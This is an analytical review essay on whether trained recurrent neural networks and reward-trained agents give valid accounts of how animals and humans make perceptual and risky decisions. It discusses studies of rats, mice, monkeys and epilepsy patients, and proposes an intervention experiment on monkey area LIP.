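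After training the networks, the researchers measured each one's accuracy by the steepness of its psychometric curve, its bias by the curve's sideways shift, and its speed by the average response time on correct trials. All three varied widely. Some networks were fast and inaccurate, some slow and accurate, and some leaned towards one answer. Like rats, the networks were on average faster and more accurate when they had both flashes and clicks.

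Networks that behaved differently also tended to differ internally. Those with more units that responded to both the choice and the type of stimulus tended to answer faster (r = −0.45 between number of such units and response time). Those with more silent units tended to be slower (r = 0.49) and more accurate (r = 0.36). Researchers could look for similar relations between recordings from individual animals and the animals' speed, although correlations across networks don't show that these units cause the difference. Wierda and colleagues also found that an extra input could shift a trained network from one strategy to another, and they suggest that something similar may explain why mice change strategy within a session.

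Wierda and colleagues gave their networks the same training and let their accuracy differ, so the differences between these networks aren't solution degeneracy in the strict sense, which requires equal performance. Huang and colleagues trained all their networks to the same error before comparing them. Wierda and colleagues' method is closer to what happens with animals.

Random starting connections stand in for inborn differences between animals, but it remains unknown whether they produce the right kind of variation. In the experiments of Pagan and colleagues, the thousand trained networks varied much less in their mechanisms than the rats did. A useful test would compare the whole spread of behaviour and neural activity in a group of networks with that in a group of animals doing the same task.

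Huang and Rajan (2026), in a plain-language account of the 3,400 networks, recommend choosing how much the networks should vary based on the research question. They suggest larger networks, regularization or harder tasks for finding a shared mechanism, and smaller networks or weaker feature learning for modeling individuals. But if a researcher adjusts these settings until the networks vary as much as the animals, the amount of variation has been fitted to the data.

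### Efficiency and noise as tie-breakers

When many networks do a task equally well, a researcher can ask which of them would suit a brain, which has to save energy and work with noisy parts. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, studied this with a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. A linear network receives a single number and must give it back after a delay τ. Its output at other times doesn't matter. Among the networks that succeed, they looked for the one with the lowest cost

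total activity over time + λ × (size of the connections)

where both quantities are sums of squares and λ sets how much large connections cost relative to activity.

If only the connections are penalized, the best network holds the number in one persistent pattern of activity, much like a line attractor. Ordinary training from small starting connections leads to nearly the same solution. If only activity is penalized, the best networks can instead pass the number along a chain of units, with activity that starts very weak, grows as it travels, and reaches full size just in time for the answer.

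A network that stores the number in a single fading pattern needs at least about 2.7τ of activity, in the units of the model, while a chain of N units can get close to πτ/N, which is about 0.03τ for 100 units. But the chain amplifies any noise that enters along it, so the networks that used the least activity were also the most sensitive to noise. Braun and colleagues found that in a network without recurrence, noise in the connections favours both small activity and small connections. In a recurrent network, however, reducing activity conflicts with resisting noise.

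Early in the delay, the units in the chain that most affect the final answer have low activity. An analysis that keeps only the patterns with the most variance, as targeted dimensionality reduction does at its first step, could therefore discard their activity as noise. Qian and Pehlevan report a similar mismatch in the premotor cortex of animals performing a memory task. In their modeling of that area, the best match came from networks that were robust to noise and under moderate pressure to keep activity low.

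Saving energy therefore doesn't always favour the solution with the fewest parts, although Yamins and Nayebi speculate that energy efficiency would make brains minimal. Which solution uses the least energy depends on what the brain uses energy for. In the model, λ and the weight given to noise are free settings. The match with the premotor cortex would be stronger evidence if physiologists separately measured the relative energy use of spikes and synapses and the amount of neural noise.

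## Do unbiological training and parts disqualify the networks?

Brains use energy for spikes and synapses, and the networks have neither. They consist of numbers that a computer adjusts by a procedure nobody has found in an animal. Critics argue that such a system can't show how an animal decides, however well it does the task, but some parts of this objection are stronger than others.

### What the networks leave out

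Critics usually begin with backpropagation through time. To correct a connection, the procedure needs a record of the units' activity at every step of the trial and the strengths of the connections from that point to the output. A synapse has no obvious access to either. A single chemical signal for "better than expected" couldn't replace this information, because backpropagation gives each unit its own correction. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites* describes an experiment on one possible solution, in which neurons receive individual corrections through their dendrites, the branches that collect input from other neurons. The learning rule may also vary within a neuron. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) imaged single synapses in mice that were learning a movement and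 found that those on the upper and lower dendrites followed different rules.

Networks also need far more practice than animals. In *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026), networks of 64 units trained for three million trials on each of five perceptual decision tasks. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, trained 40 mice on a visual decision. Thirty reached 70% correct, after a median of 3,376 trials, about 900 times fewer than the networks' three million. That ratio exaggerates the gap, because the networks kept training for a preset number of trials and started from random connections, whereas a mouse starts with a working visual system. Song and colleagues' agent needed only about 7,000 trials. The amount of practice matters most when explaining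 a habit that more practice might remove, such as the rats' neglect of past trials after an error.

Most neurons either excite all the neurons they contact or inhibit all of them, a pattern called Dale's law. A unit in an ordinary network can excite some units and inhibit others. With enough units, the law doesn't restrict what a network can compute. If a network's firing rates can't fall below zero, researchers can replace each unit with two copies that receive the same input. One copy keeps the positive outgoing connections and the other keeps the negative ones. Every unit still receives the same total input, so the doubled network gives the same answers. Researchers can also impose the law from the start of training, as Wierda and colleagues did.

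Real inhibitory neurons, however, come in several types. *Selective filtering of relevant sensory signals in parietal cortex* reports recordings from mice that used a sound to choose an arm of a virtual maze. The average activity of excitatory neurons and of one inhibitory type rose through the middle of the trial, while another inhibitory type followed a different time course. A network with one kind of inhibitory unit can't show what each type contributes.

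Neurons send spikes, while most network units pass on a continuous number. The difference may not matter much if a decision depends on the combined activity of many neurons. *Variational online learning of neural dynamics* (2017) uses a simulated decision circuit of 2,000 spiking neurons whose combined activity reduces to two dimensions. But the circuit's builders wired it to have two stable states, one for each answer, so it shows only that spiking neurons can behave this simply.

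The networks' lack of delays is a bigger problem, because researchers compare their response times with those of animals and humans. Stine and colleagues could distinguish accumulation from extrema detection only with an estimate of the non-decision time, and a network without sensory and motor delays gives no realistic value for it.

### Four ways to train the same network

One way to find out whether backpropagation matters is to replace it. McMahan, Kleinman and Kao (2021), in *Learning rule influences recurrent network representations but not attractor structure*, trained networks of 50 units on a simplified random-dot task and on the context-dependent task of Mante and colleagues. They stopped training a network when it was right on more than 90% of 2,000 test trials. Besides backpropagation through time, they used three other procedures:

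- A genetic algorithm started with 50 random networks, kept the five best, made 50 slightly altered copies of those, and repeated the process. It never calculated an error for an individual connection.
- A Hebbian rule gave each connection a running trace, which grew when activity in the sending unit coincided with unusual activity in the receiving unit. After the trial, the connection changed in proportion to its trace, multiplied by the difference between the error on that trial and the usual error.
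- An algorithm called full-FORCE pushed the network to match the activity of a second, random network that received the correct answers as input.

The Hebbian rule is the most biologically realistic of the four. The change in each connection depends only on the activity of the two units it joins and on one signal that all connections share, which a chemical such as dopamine could carry.

McMahan and colleagues held the input constant at several levels and found the states each network settled into. When the evidence was as noisy as in the 2013 study, the layout of these states did not depend on the training procedure. The silhouette score, which is near 1 when networks form separate groups by training procedure and near 0 when the groups overlap, was −0.02 for the dots task and 0.003 for the context task. The activity patterns also overlapped, although those of the Hebbian networks were more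 scattered.

When the researchers made the context task harder by raising the number of contexts from two to six, the score for activity patterns rose from 0.10 to 0.44, while the score for settled states stayed near zero. But networks trained with the Hebbian rule or full-FORCE never reached 90% correct with more than two contexts, so the result for harder tasks compares only backpropagation with the genetic algorithm, neither of which resembles how an individual animal learns.

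The amount of noise in the evidence could matter more than the training procedure. When the noise variance was 0.1 instead of 1, networks that had learned the dots task in different ways ended up with clearly different layouts (a score of 0.45). When the input stopped, networks trained with little noise had a single stable state, so their output slowly decayed towards zero, while those trained with more noise had two stable states and could hold their answer indefinitely. With more than three contexts, the noise level no longer made a difference.

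This is a problem for models of the plain random-dot task, the simplest of these tasks and so the one where arbitrary choices matter most. An experimenter can match the noise on the screen but not the unknown noise in the animal's visual system. Pagan and colleagues showed with engineered networks that the layout of settled states is also a coarse measure. Nobody has repeated their analysis for networks trained with a Hebbian rule.

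Other design choices can change the mechanism too. In a delayed-reach task, a monkey sees a target, waits, and reaches for it after a go signal. Networks of 100 units can reproduce the hand movements and several features of motor cortex activity in at least two ways, depending on the form of the go signal. If the signal switches to a new level and stays there, the network has one stable region for each input, and the signal moves the activity between them. If the signal is a 150-millisecond pulse, the network has two stable regions for the same input, and the pulse must push the activity across the boundary between them. After a pulse shorter than about 85 milliseconds, the activity falls back and the hand returns to the start.

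The function that turns a unit's input into its activity also matters. With tanh, a penalty on high activity led these networks to prepare the reach while they waited, as motor cortex does. With a function that cuts off at zero, they hardly prepared at any penalty size. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* traces another difference between networks to the size of their output connections before training. In some networks the largest patterns of activity line up with the output, and in others they don't. Brain recordings can help to tell the two kinds apart, so researchers can check their choice of connection size against an animal.

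### Comparing the learning itself

If a network's training is unlike an animal's learning, the difference should appear as they learn. In *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023) followed 26 rats as they learned to tell two objects apart on a screen. By the end, more than half the rats were earning over 99% of the highest reward rate possible for an animal with their eyesight, as estimated with the drift-diffusion model. At the beginning, they earned much less than they could have because they answered slowly, when a rat that can't yet tell the objects apart does best by guessing quickly. One rat gave up over 20% of its possible reward rate this way.

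To explain this, the researchers built a network that multiplies each moment's input by a set of weights and accumulates the result to a threshold. After each trial, gradient descent (small changes to the weights in the direction that reduces the error) improves the weights. They showed that, on average, this network behaves like a drift-diffusion model whose signal gets clearer with practice. When accuracy is still close to 50%,

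learning speed ∝ T/(T + D)

reward rate ≈ 0.5/(T + D)

where T is the decision time and D is the rest of the time each trial takes. If D is 4 seconds, deciding for 2 seconds instead of 0.5 triples the learning speed (0.33 against 0.11) and costs a quarter of the reward (0.083 against 0.111 rewards per second). In the model, starting slowly and speeding up later earned more in total than maximising the reward rate from the start.

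Masís and colleagues tested this on rats that already knew the task. They made seven rats respond to new objects more slowly than their own average, and five respond faster. The slow group learned faster, even after the researchers accounted for the accuracy gained just from looking longer. In another experiment, 16 rats shown new, visible objects slowed down for many sessions. Eight rats shown transparent or nearly transparent objects, from which they could learn nothing, slowed down only for the first half of a session and then responded faster than before. A rat with a fixed threshold would not have changed its speed in this way.

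The researchers built the running total into the network and chose the rules for setting the threshold, so the network did not discover accumulation. The experiments support the idea that rats look longer when there is something to learn, but they are weak evidence that rats learn by anything like gradient descent, since almost any learner that benefits from longer looks would face the same trade-off.

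Mice trained by Liebana and colleagues allow a closer comparison. They did a striped-patch task like the International Brain Laboratory's but without blocks, and the task stayed the same from the first day. Many mice developed an early preference for one side. Those that preferred the right later tended to choose right when they saw a patch there and left when they didn't. Those that preferred the left did the reverse, and other mice learned to use both sides. The strategies were about equally accurate, and a mouse's early bias predicted its strategy weeks later.

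The researchers also measured dopamine, a chemical signal that neuroscientists associate with reward prediction errors (the δ of the reward-trained agents). In the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine rose in response to patches on the side a mouse used but hardly responded to patches on the other side, even when the mouse was equally accurate there. When the researchers suppressed dopamine release in this region throughout training, five mice stayed near 50% correct. In trained one-sided mice, stimulating release after errors changed choices only for patches on the side they used, whereas giving them water after errors shifted the whole psychometric curve.

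To explain these findings, Liebana and colleagues built a small network with two layers of connections. The strength of an association between a patch and a choice is the product of two connections, a and b, one in each layer. Gradient descent changes each in proportion to the other:

Δa ∝ bδ and Δb ∝ aδ

The product ab therefore grows at a rate proportional to (a² + b²)δ. For the same δ, an association with both connections at 0.2 grows four times as fast as one with both at 0.1, whereas in a one-layer network the two would grow equally fast. Two layers thus turn a small early advantage into a lasting one. A mouse that mostly chooses right also learns sooner that choosing right is rewarded when the patch is on the right. Learning is very slow while all the connections are weak, so performance stays near 50% correct for a long time. The two-layer network reproduced this plateau and the one-sided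 strategies, and the one-layer version reproduced neither.

Some biological details affected whether the network resembled the mice. The basic network connected each visual input to its own hidden unit, much as the brain keeps the two sides of the visual field apart. When every input was connected to every hidden unit, the network no longer resembled the mice. When only the visual inputs were fully connected, it still resembled them as long as no connection could become negative. Without that limit, every simulated mouse learned to use both sides equally. The limit on signs therefore changed what this network learned, even though it does not change what a large enough network can compute.

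The two-layer model explains which animals learn which strategy, which is much better evidence for gradient-like learning than the rats' response times are. The objection to backpropagation still stands, because the model's first layer changes in proportion to b, the strength of a later connection, and a synapse seems unable to obtain that information. A single prediction error explained the choice and dopamine data as well as several separate errors did, and only the stimulation experiments required separate ones. Liebana and colleagues add that other learning rules might account for some aspects of their data.

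The conference abstract *Learning flexible decision-making in rats and recurrent neural networks* (Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares the order in which rats and networks learned the parts of Pagan and colleagues' task, which uses pulses of sound. Almost all the networks first formed a line attractor, which let them add up evidence, and then learned to use the context. Rats followed the same order. Networks of 100 units all learned in much the same way, whereas networks of 20 units varied about as much as the rats did, in both speed and the solutions they found. A second abstract, *Learning flexible decision-making in rat model of Fragile X syndrome* (2026), reports that the order was consistent across a large sample of rats over months of training, and that networks learning at different speeds reproduced it.

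The networks faced the full task from the beginning, so the order in which they picked up its parts came from learning, whereas the rats' order may partly reflect their training in stages of increasing complexity. The rewards could also produce this order in very different learners. If the two features point the same way on half the trials, an animal that adds up both and ignores the context will, on clear trials, be right whenever they agree and about half the time when they conflict, or 75% overall. Using the context can help it much only after it has reached that point. Rats that met the full task on their first day would provide a fairer comparison.

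### One neuron, two signals

A unit in a network adds up its inputs and sends out one number, as if a neuron were a single point. In *Dendritic computation for abstract rule-based flexible decision-making*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) imaged two places in the same neuron while mice made decisions. They studied neurons in the auditory cortex that send signals out of the cortex. The mice judged whether a sound was high or low and answered left or right for water. The boundary between "high" and "low" moved without warning, so some sounds required opposite answers at different times, and the mice had to infer the current rule from their rewards.

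The neurons' apical dendrites, the branches that reach towards the surface of the brain, mostly carried signals about the rule the mouse had inferred, while the cell body mostly carried signals about the sound. Zhang Miao (2026) reports in *China Youth Daily* that both also carried a signal of the choice. When the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells that suppress the dendrites, the choice signal in the cell body weakened, according to Zheng Haowei (2026) in *China Science Daily*. In the group's earlier experiments, which required no inference about rules, signals in the dendrites and cell bodies had tended to match.

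The task itself requires only point-like neurons, although Xinhua's *Chinese team reveals how brain neurons support flexible decision-making* (2026) describes such decisions as difficult to explain with them. Suppose the pitch of a sound, x, ranges from −1 to +1, and the boundary between "low" and "high" is at −0.5 under one rule and +0.5 under the other. A unit will always be right if it adds 0.5 to x under the first rule, subtracts 0.5 under the second, and answers "high" when the total is above zero. Something else must supply the rule, but recurrent networks of point-like units can learn to infer it, as the network of Schaeffer and colleagues did with the blocks in the mouse task.

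The study shows that these neurons combine a rule and a sound internally, but it doesn't show that a decision requires such neurons. A weaker choice signal in the auditory cortex doesn't by itself mean that a mouse decides worse. The inhibitory cells that the researchers activated also contact other neurons, so some of the effect may not come from the dendrites.

The division between rule and sound may be specific to this area or task. Scheib and colleagues (*eLife*) found that in mice that learned to lick in a new direction, the outermost dendrites of similar neurons in the frontal cortex mainly carried sensory cues. *Tuft dendrites in frontal motor cortex enable flexible learning* reports that activating cells that inhibit such dendrites impaired relearning after a rule change but left earlier learning intact. If that holds elsewhere, dendrites may matter more for learning a decision rule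 than for applying it.

The dendrite recordings are evidence against treating one unit as one neuron. A rule signal that stays in the dendrites may be faint or absent in electrode recordings, which mostly pick up spikes, the cell's output. A network could therefore match those recordings closely while holding the rule in the wrong place. In *Flexible integration of natural stimuli by auditory cortical neurons*, Ang, Clopath and Kozlov (2026) also played pairs of mouse calls to mice and found that single neurons combined the two sounds in more than one way, whereas a typical network applies one fixed function to every unit and input.

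A modeller can answer the objection that units are simpler than real neurons by using several units for each neuron. In *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, Bicknell and Häusser (2021) simulated single neurons with realistic dendrites and found that they could learn computations usually associated with whole networks by adjusting their synapses. If one neuron can compute what a small network computes, a small network of simple units can represent one neuron. But then a measure such as the share of a network's units that resemble LIP neurons loses its meaning.

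### When a model may leave details out

Defenders of the networks reply that every useful model leaves things out, and that a network meant as an account of the algorithm, in Marr's sense, needs no spikes or dendrites. This reply is convincing when researchers have varied the missing detail and the conclusion has not changed. In the context-dependent task, networks formed line attractors under four training procedures in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues, and across many architectures in the 2019 survey. A genetic algorithm and a Hebbian rule also produced line attractors, so they are hard to attribute to backpropagation. The reply is weaker for the plain random-dot task, where the settled states changed with the noise and, when noise was low, with the training procedure.

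The reply that the learning rule and wiring are only implementation details fails when the conclusion is about those details. It fails for a network used to explain how mice come to favour one side, because the one-layer and fully connected networks learned differently. It also fails for explanations based on stages of learning, such as the suggestion by Tsuda and colleagues that monkeys and people are at different points on one path. Backpropagation may pass through stages that a brain's learning rule skips, even if both end at the same solution.

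## Do predictions and interventions confirm the likeness?

Neuroscientists would worry less about missing spikes and dendrites if a network correctly predicted something about an animal that nobody had yet measured. In most comparisons so far, researchers already had the animal's data and looked for a network that matched. Such matches are easy to get by trying many networks. Suppose a network with the wrong mechanism has a one-in-five chance of matching some feature of an animal's brain activity by luck. A researcher who tries 20 such networks, varying the noise, the number of units or the analysis, will find at least one match with probability 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99. If the researcher instead writes down one network's prediction before testing the animal, a wrong network succeeds only 20% of the time. Assuming that the right network always matches, a success multiplies the odds in its favour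 by 5 (1/0.2) when the prediction came first, but by only about 1.01 (1/0.99) when the researcher tried 20 networks.

For a prediction to be a fair test of a network, the data must not have influenced the choice of network or the way it was compared with the animal, regardless of when the prediction was made. This is why the link that Pagan and colleagues found between rats' neural responses and their choices is persuasive. A prediction is also informative only if rival explanations don't lead to the same prediction, and the same is true of a match between network and animal.

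Interventions address a different weakness. A signal can follow a decision closely without contributing to it, just as a speedometer follows a car's speed without affecting it.

### Mice that learned from the wrong examples

In *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, Bowler, Azhar and colleagues (2025) used networks to plan an experiment on mice. They first released the study as a preprint. *Nature Neuroscience* has since published it, according to University of Utah Health's *New Study Uses Neural Networks to Reveal How Experience Shapes Learning* (2026).

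In their task, a mouse smells the same odour twice, with a three-second gap. Each presentation is either short (2 seconds) or long (5 seconds). If the two differ, the mouse can earn water by licking after the second one. If both are short, it should not lick. Mice usually begin with an easier version, called shaping, that contains only the rewarded trials, short-long and long-short.

The researchers trained networks of 128 units on a simulated version of the task. Networks that spent the first 300 of 1,000 training blocks on shaping learned the task without errors. Networks that started with the full task often responded too early, after the long first odour of a long-short trial. In these unshaped networks, activity drifted towards a response while the odour was present and back when it stopped. In the shaped networks, activity followed a closed loop when there was no odour, and an odour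 pulled it off the loop towards a fixed point. These networks responded only after a suitable sequence of odours and gaps.

The choice of easy trials mattered too. Networks shaped on short-long trials alone did no better than unshaped ones. Some networks shaped on long-short trials alone learned the full task and others failed, although they differed only in their random starting connections and noise.

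Bowler and colleagues then shaped four mice on short-long trials alone, to test the networks' prediction that these mice would mistakenly lick after any long odour. The mice still did so after eight days on the full task. They were right on all the short-short and short-long trials but none of the long-short ones, which made 75% of trials overall. This was significantly worse than the performance of 16 mice that had received the usual shaping (p = 0.002).

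The networks also predicted a difference in brain activity. The researchers trained a decoder to estimate how much time had passed in one type of trial, then tested it on the other types. The decoder transferred much better in shaped networks, which tracked time similarly across trial types. In recordings from the medial entorhinal cortex, a temporal lobe region that mice need for this task, the decoder likewise transferred worse in mice shaped on short-long trials alone than in mice with the usual shaping (p = 0.009). Activity in the mice with the usual shaping also followed a loop like the one in the shaped networks.

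The researchers made these predictions before the experiment, but the behavioural prediction was not very risky. During shaping, the four mice had received water only after a long odour, so simply associating long odours with water would also lead them to lick after long odours. It is less obvious that they would persist for eight days while missing a quarter of the possible correct answers.

The evidence from the recordings has a different problem. The researchers implanted electrodes in the mice with the usual shaping only after those mice were right on more than 70% of trials, but in the other mice before the full task began. The two groups' neural activity may therefore differ because one group had learned the task and the other hadn't, whatever caused that difference in learning. The comparison of decoders also used only eight sessions from four mice and five from another four, and treated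 the sessions as independent.

### Odours the networks had never met

A second set of predictions concerned new kinds of trial. Shaped networks responded to two long odours, to two medium odours of 3.5 seconds, and to a single odour of 10 seconds, so mice were predicted to lick on these trials too. A mouse that had learned to lick when two durations differ should ignore the first two kinds, and would have nothing to compare on the third. Three well-trained mice licked on all three kinds, much more than on short-short trials. The new trials made up only one trial in five and never earned water, so the mice had little chance to learn to lick on them.

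This is good evidence that the mice were not comparing the two durations, and the response to the single odour surprised the researchers. But the timing of the trials allows a simpler explanation, as the table shows.

| Trial | Odours and gap | First odour's start to last odour's end | Mice licked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-short | 2 + 3 + 2 s | 7 s | rarely |
| Short-long | 2 + 3 + 5 s | 10 s | yes |
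| Long-short | 5 + 3 + 2 s | 10 s | yes |
| Medium-medium | 3.5 + 3 + 3.5 s | 10 s | yes |
| Long-long | 5 + 3 + 5 s | 13 s | yes |
| Single odour | 10 s | 10 s | yes |

A mouse could do the whole task by timing from the start of the first odour and licking whenever an odour ends about ten seconds or more later. This strategy would also make it lick on all three new kinds of trial. The shaped networks may do something similar, since they keep track of elapsed time, but their success doesn't show that the mice share their loop and fixed point. Two short odours separated by six seconds would also end at ten seconds. A mouse using the timing strategy should lick after them, while a mouse that waits for a long odour shouldn't. The networks' response to that trial would be a riskier prediction of what the mice do.

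### Agents and patients inflating balloons

Price, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-dimensional factorized neural computations underlie risk-adaptive choices*, started with agents trained by reward. In their task, the player inflates a balloon and can stop at any time to bank points. Bigger balloons are worth more, but a popped balloon is worth nothing. For the agents, the balloons in each run of 50 popped at sizes near a hidden average, which the agent had to discover.

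The researchers trained 400 agents, ten for each of 40 combinations of training settings, and sorted them by the activity patterns of their recurrent units. They called 227 agents "Bimodal" and 60 "Explorers", and set aside 113 that seemed to be a mixture. The two types also played differently, although the sorting had not used their choices. Bimodal agents stopped early in runs of small balloons and went much further in runs of large ones. Explorers searched cautiously for the hidden average and earned fewer points.

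The human participants were 44 patients with drug-resistant epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to monitor their seizures. They completed 47 sessions, of which the researchers classed 38 as Bimodal and 9 as Explorer. The electrodes recorded 597 neurons in the frontal and temporal lobes, 473 in Bimodal sessions and 124 in Explorer sessions. When a balloon appeared, the pooled activity of the Bimodal neurons moved along separate arcs arranged in order of balloon size, as in the Bimodal agents, so the neural prediction succeeded for this type. It failed for the Explorer type, because the neurons showed no such order and their activity did not look like that of the Explorer agents.

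Price and colleagues present the two types as predictions from the agents, but the only analysis choice they say they made in advance was to examine the period from 0.2 to 1.2 seconds after the balloon appeared. They first classified people using definitions based on the agents, found that one person could meet both, and switched to an algorithm that grouped sessions by score, popping rate and inflation times. They then report that Bimodal participants scored higher and inflated the most valuable balloons for longer, but this result partly follows from the grouping, which used those same measures. The human task was also easier to figure out than the agents' task, because each balloon's colour showed how large it was likely to grow, and the researchers had explained the colours beforehand.

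The neural evidence is also weak. Only 4.2% of the Bimodal neurons and 5.6% of the Explorer neurons responded differently to the different balloon sizes, and about 5% would do so by chance at the threshold used. The comparison of the two groups' activity patterns uses three colours, which give only three pairs. The Bimodal group had nearly four times as many neurons, so its pooled activity would look more orderly even if the two groups were the same. Price and colleagues checked this by drawing equal-sized samples, but the real difference between the groups was smaller than the differences in those samples, which is hard to read as confirmation.

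The mice judged the timing of clear odours and the patients weighed a risk. Unlike random-dot tasks, neither task required combining noisy samples of evidence. The two studies show how to test a network on new data, but they provide no evidence that trained networks accumulate evidence as monkeys do.

### When the matching brain area may not make the choice

In the random-dots task, much of the neural evidence for trained networks is that their units behave like neurons in LIP, but researchers still disagree about whether LIP activity helps to produce the animal's choice.

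Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from neurons in MT and LIP in two monkeys and then silenced each area with a drug. When the motion was the same, the probability of correctly guessing a monkey's choice from a single neuron's activity averaged 0.70 for LIP and only 0.54 for MT, where 0.5 is chance. But silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%, while silencing LIP reduced it by a statistically insignificant 3.7% over 21 sessions. The drug did work in LIP, because it shifted the monkeys' choices in a separate task where they could freely look at either of two remembered targets.

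The electrical stimulation experiment by Hanks and colleagues suggests the opposite. Stimulating LIP at 24 sites biased choices by about as much as adding 1–2% coherence to the dots. In one monkey, a head start for one answer, equal to about 17% of the distance to the bound, accounted for the effect. At 0% coherence in the drift-diffusion model, that head start should raise choices of the favoured target from 50% to about 58% ((1 + 0.17)/2). It should also make decisions for that target about 12% faster and decisions against it about 10% slower. Stimulating MT acted like adding 9.3% coherence, with no head start. Katz and colleagues object that the current can also activate areas connected to LIP, so the effect may not come from LIP itself.

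Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, offer an explanation for the conflict. They silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys, covering about 1.5 times the volume that Katz and colleagues had. Two of the monkeys judged random dots and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials, all four avoided the target on the side opposite the silenced area. This bias faded over a few hundred trials, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received the drug, it also weakened from one session to the next. Other neurons had apparently taken over. Averaging over a long session would hide most of this effect.

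That doesn't settle the dispute, because Katz and colleagues had looked for signs of compensation within and across sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that enough LIP neurons remained active in the earlier experiment to take over faster. They also suggest that the display, whose moving elements were very visible, may have given the monkeys less reason to add up evidence. This second suggestion is less convincing, because Katz and colleagues also found no impairment with ordinary moving dots, and Hyafil and colleagues found that monkeys do add up evidence from sequences of seven motion pulses, the same number as in the Katz display.

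The effect of silencing LIP may also depend on which part researchers silence. Katz and colleagues put a choice target in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons covered, and noted that nobody had yet tried putting the motion there instead. University of Chicago's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness is crucial to decision making* describes a later experiment by Yang Zhou and David Freedman in which silencing LIP did impair monkeys' decisions about visual patterns, including moving dots. They concluded that LIP helps more with making sense of what the animal sees than with choosing where to look.

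These results are consistent with LIP contributing to decisions that other areas can still make without it. Results in rats call for similar caution. In *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015) silenced a frontal and a parietal region while rats added up sounds. Neurons in both regions track the accumulating evidence, but Katz and colleagues cite this study as showing that silencing the parietal region did not affect the rats' decisions.

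A network that resembles LIP may therefore resemble a correlate of the decision instead of the process that makes it. The agents of Wispinski and colleagues illustrate the problem. Everything an agent sees has to pass through its LSTM layer before it can affect an action, so silencing that layer would leave the agent no evidence to act on. Monkeys with part of LIP silenced on one side still judge motion about as well as before, or develop a bias that soon fades. The comparison is a little unfair, since none of these experiments silenced all of LIP on both sides. But a network with a single layer for accumulation has no other route from evidence to action, so it can't show the recovery that Jeurissen and colleagues observed.

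### Near-perfect predictions from the wrong circuit

Predictions of neural activity can also mislead if the new data are too similar to the data the model was fitted to. Nobody knows the full circuit behind a monkey's choice, so researchers can't check whether a model that predicts its activity has found the right mechanism. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, avoided this problem by using a simulated zebrafish larva whose circuit they knew completely. Like real larvae, the simulated fish swims or turns to follow moving stripes.

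The researchers recorded the activity of 36 units in the simulated circuit while the fish saw four patterns of motion. A program that uses a language model to write and improve code then used data from three of the patterns to search for models that predict this activity from past activity and visual input. On new data from the same three patterns, the best model's error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods. Its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth pattern. The model relied on connections among units in a late stage of the circuit, although these units have no connections to one another in the fish. It had replaced much of the input from the earlier stage with its own memory.

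In a second search, the researchers gave the program a list of which connections existed, but not how strong they were or whether they excited or inhibited. The best model predicted the fourth pattern much better and recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition between the two stages. Its error in the connections was more than 30 times smaller than the unconstrained model's, and its error in the response to a sudden disturbance was more than five times smaller. Some of this improvement came directly from the wiring information, which ruled out the false connections in the late stage, but the strengths and signs came from the activity alone.

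A wrong model can even predict activity more accurately than the true circuit. When Lueckmann and colleagues left out the visual input, the fish's circuit predicted its activity worse than a simple model that assumed activity would stay at its recent average. Without that input the circuit settles to rest, whereas what the fish saw drove its real activity. A researcher who records from LIP but not from the areas that send it input could have the same problem.

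The simulation had no unrecorded neurons and far less noise than a brain, so finding the right mechanism in real recordings should be harder. Its models were also fitted to data rather than trained on a task. Both kinds of model should be tested with new kinds of stimulus or with disturbances to the circuit, as Lueckmann and colleagues recommend. They cite work by Sourmpis and colleagues (2025) in which models with biological constraints were more robust than generic recurrent networks when researchers used light to alter neural activity.

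### A decisive test with random dots

A convincing experiment would start with several networks that match a monkey's accuracy and response times equally well but decide in different ways. In one, the layer that resembles LIP would hold the running total of evidence. In another, a different layer would hold the total and send a copy to the LIP-like layer. A third would use extrema detection. Before testing the animal, the researchers would briefly push the activity of the LIP-like layer towards one answer in every network and publish the results as predictions. The predictions should broadly be as follows.

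| Role of the LIP-like layer | Its activity after the push ends | Choices | Response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the running total | stays displaced | shift towards the pushed answer | shorter for that answer, longer for the other |
| Receives a copy of the total | returns to its earlier course | no change | no change |
| Triggers a choice when one sample is extreme | returns at once | shift only through answers triggered during the push | extra answers during the push, no effect on later ones |

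The researchers would then give the monkey an equivalent push while recording from LIP to measure how far the activity moved. The effect should match the network's prediction in size as well as direction. If a push at the start of a trial with 0% coherence moves activity 17% of the way to its usual level before a response, the first network predicts that the monkey will choose the pushed answer on about 58% of such trials.

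Brief pushes at random moments on a small share of trials would suit this test better than a drug that silences an area for hours, because the brain would have less chance to compensate. It may still compensate quickly, as in an experiment cited by Jeurissen and colleagues in which monkeys recovered within a single trial after researchers suppressed MT. Several areas may also hold the total jointly, in which case pushing LIP alone would give a result between the first two rows of the table. Researchers would then need networks with several areas and would have to push more than one area in the monkey.

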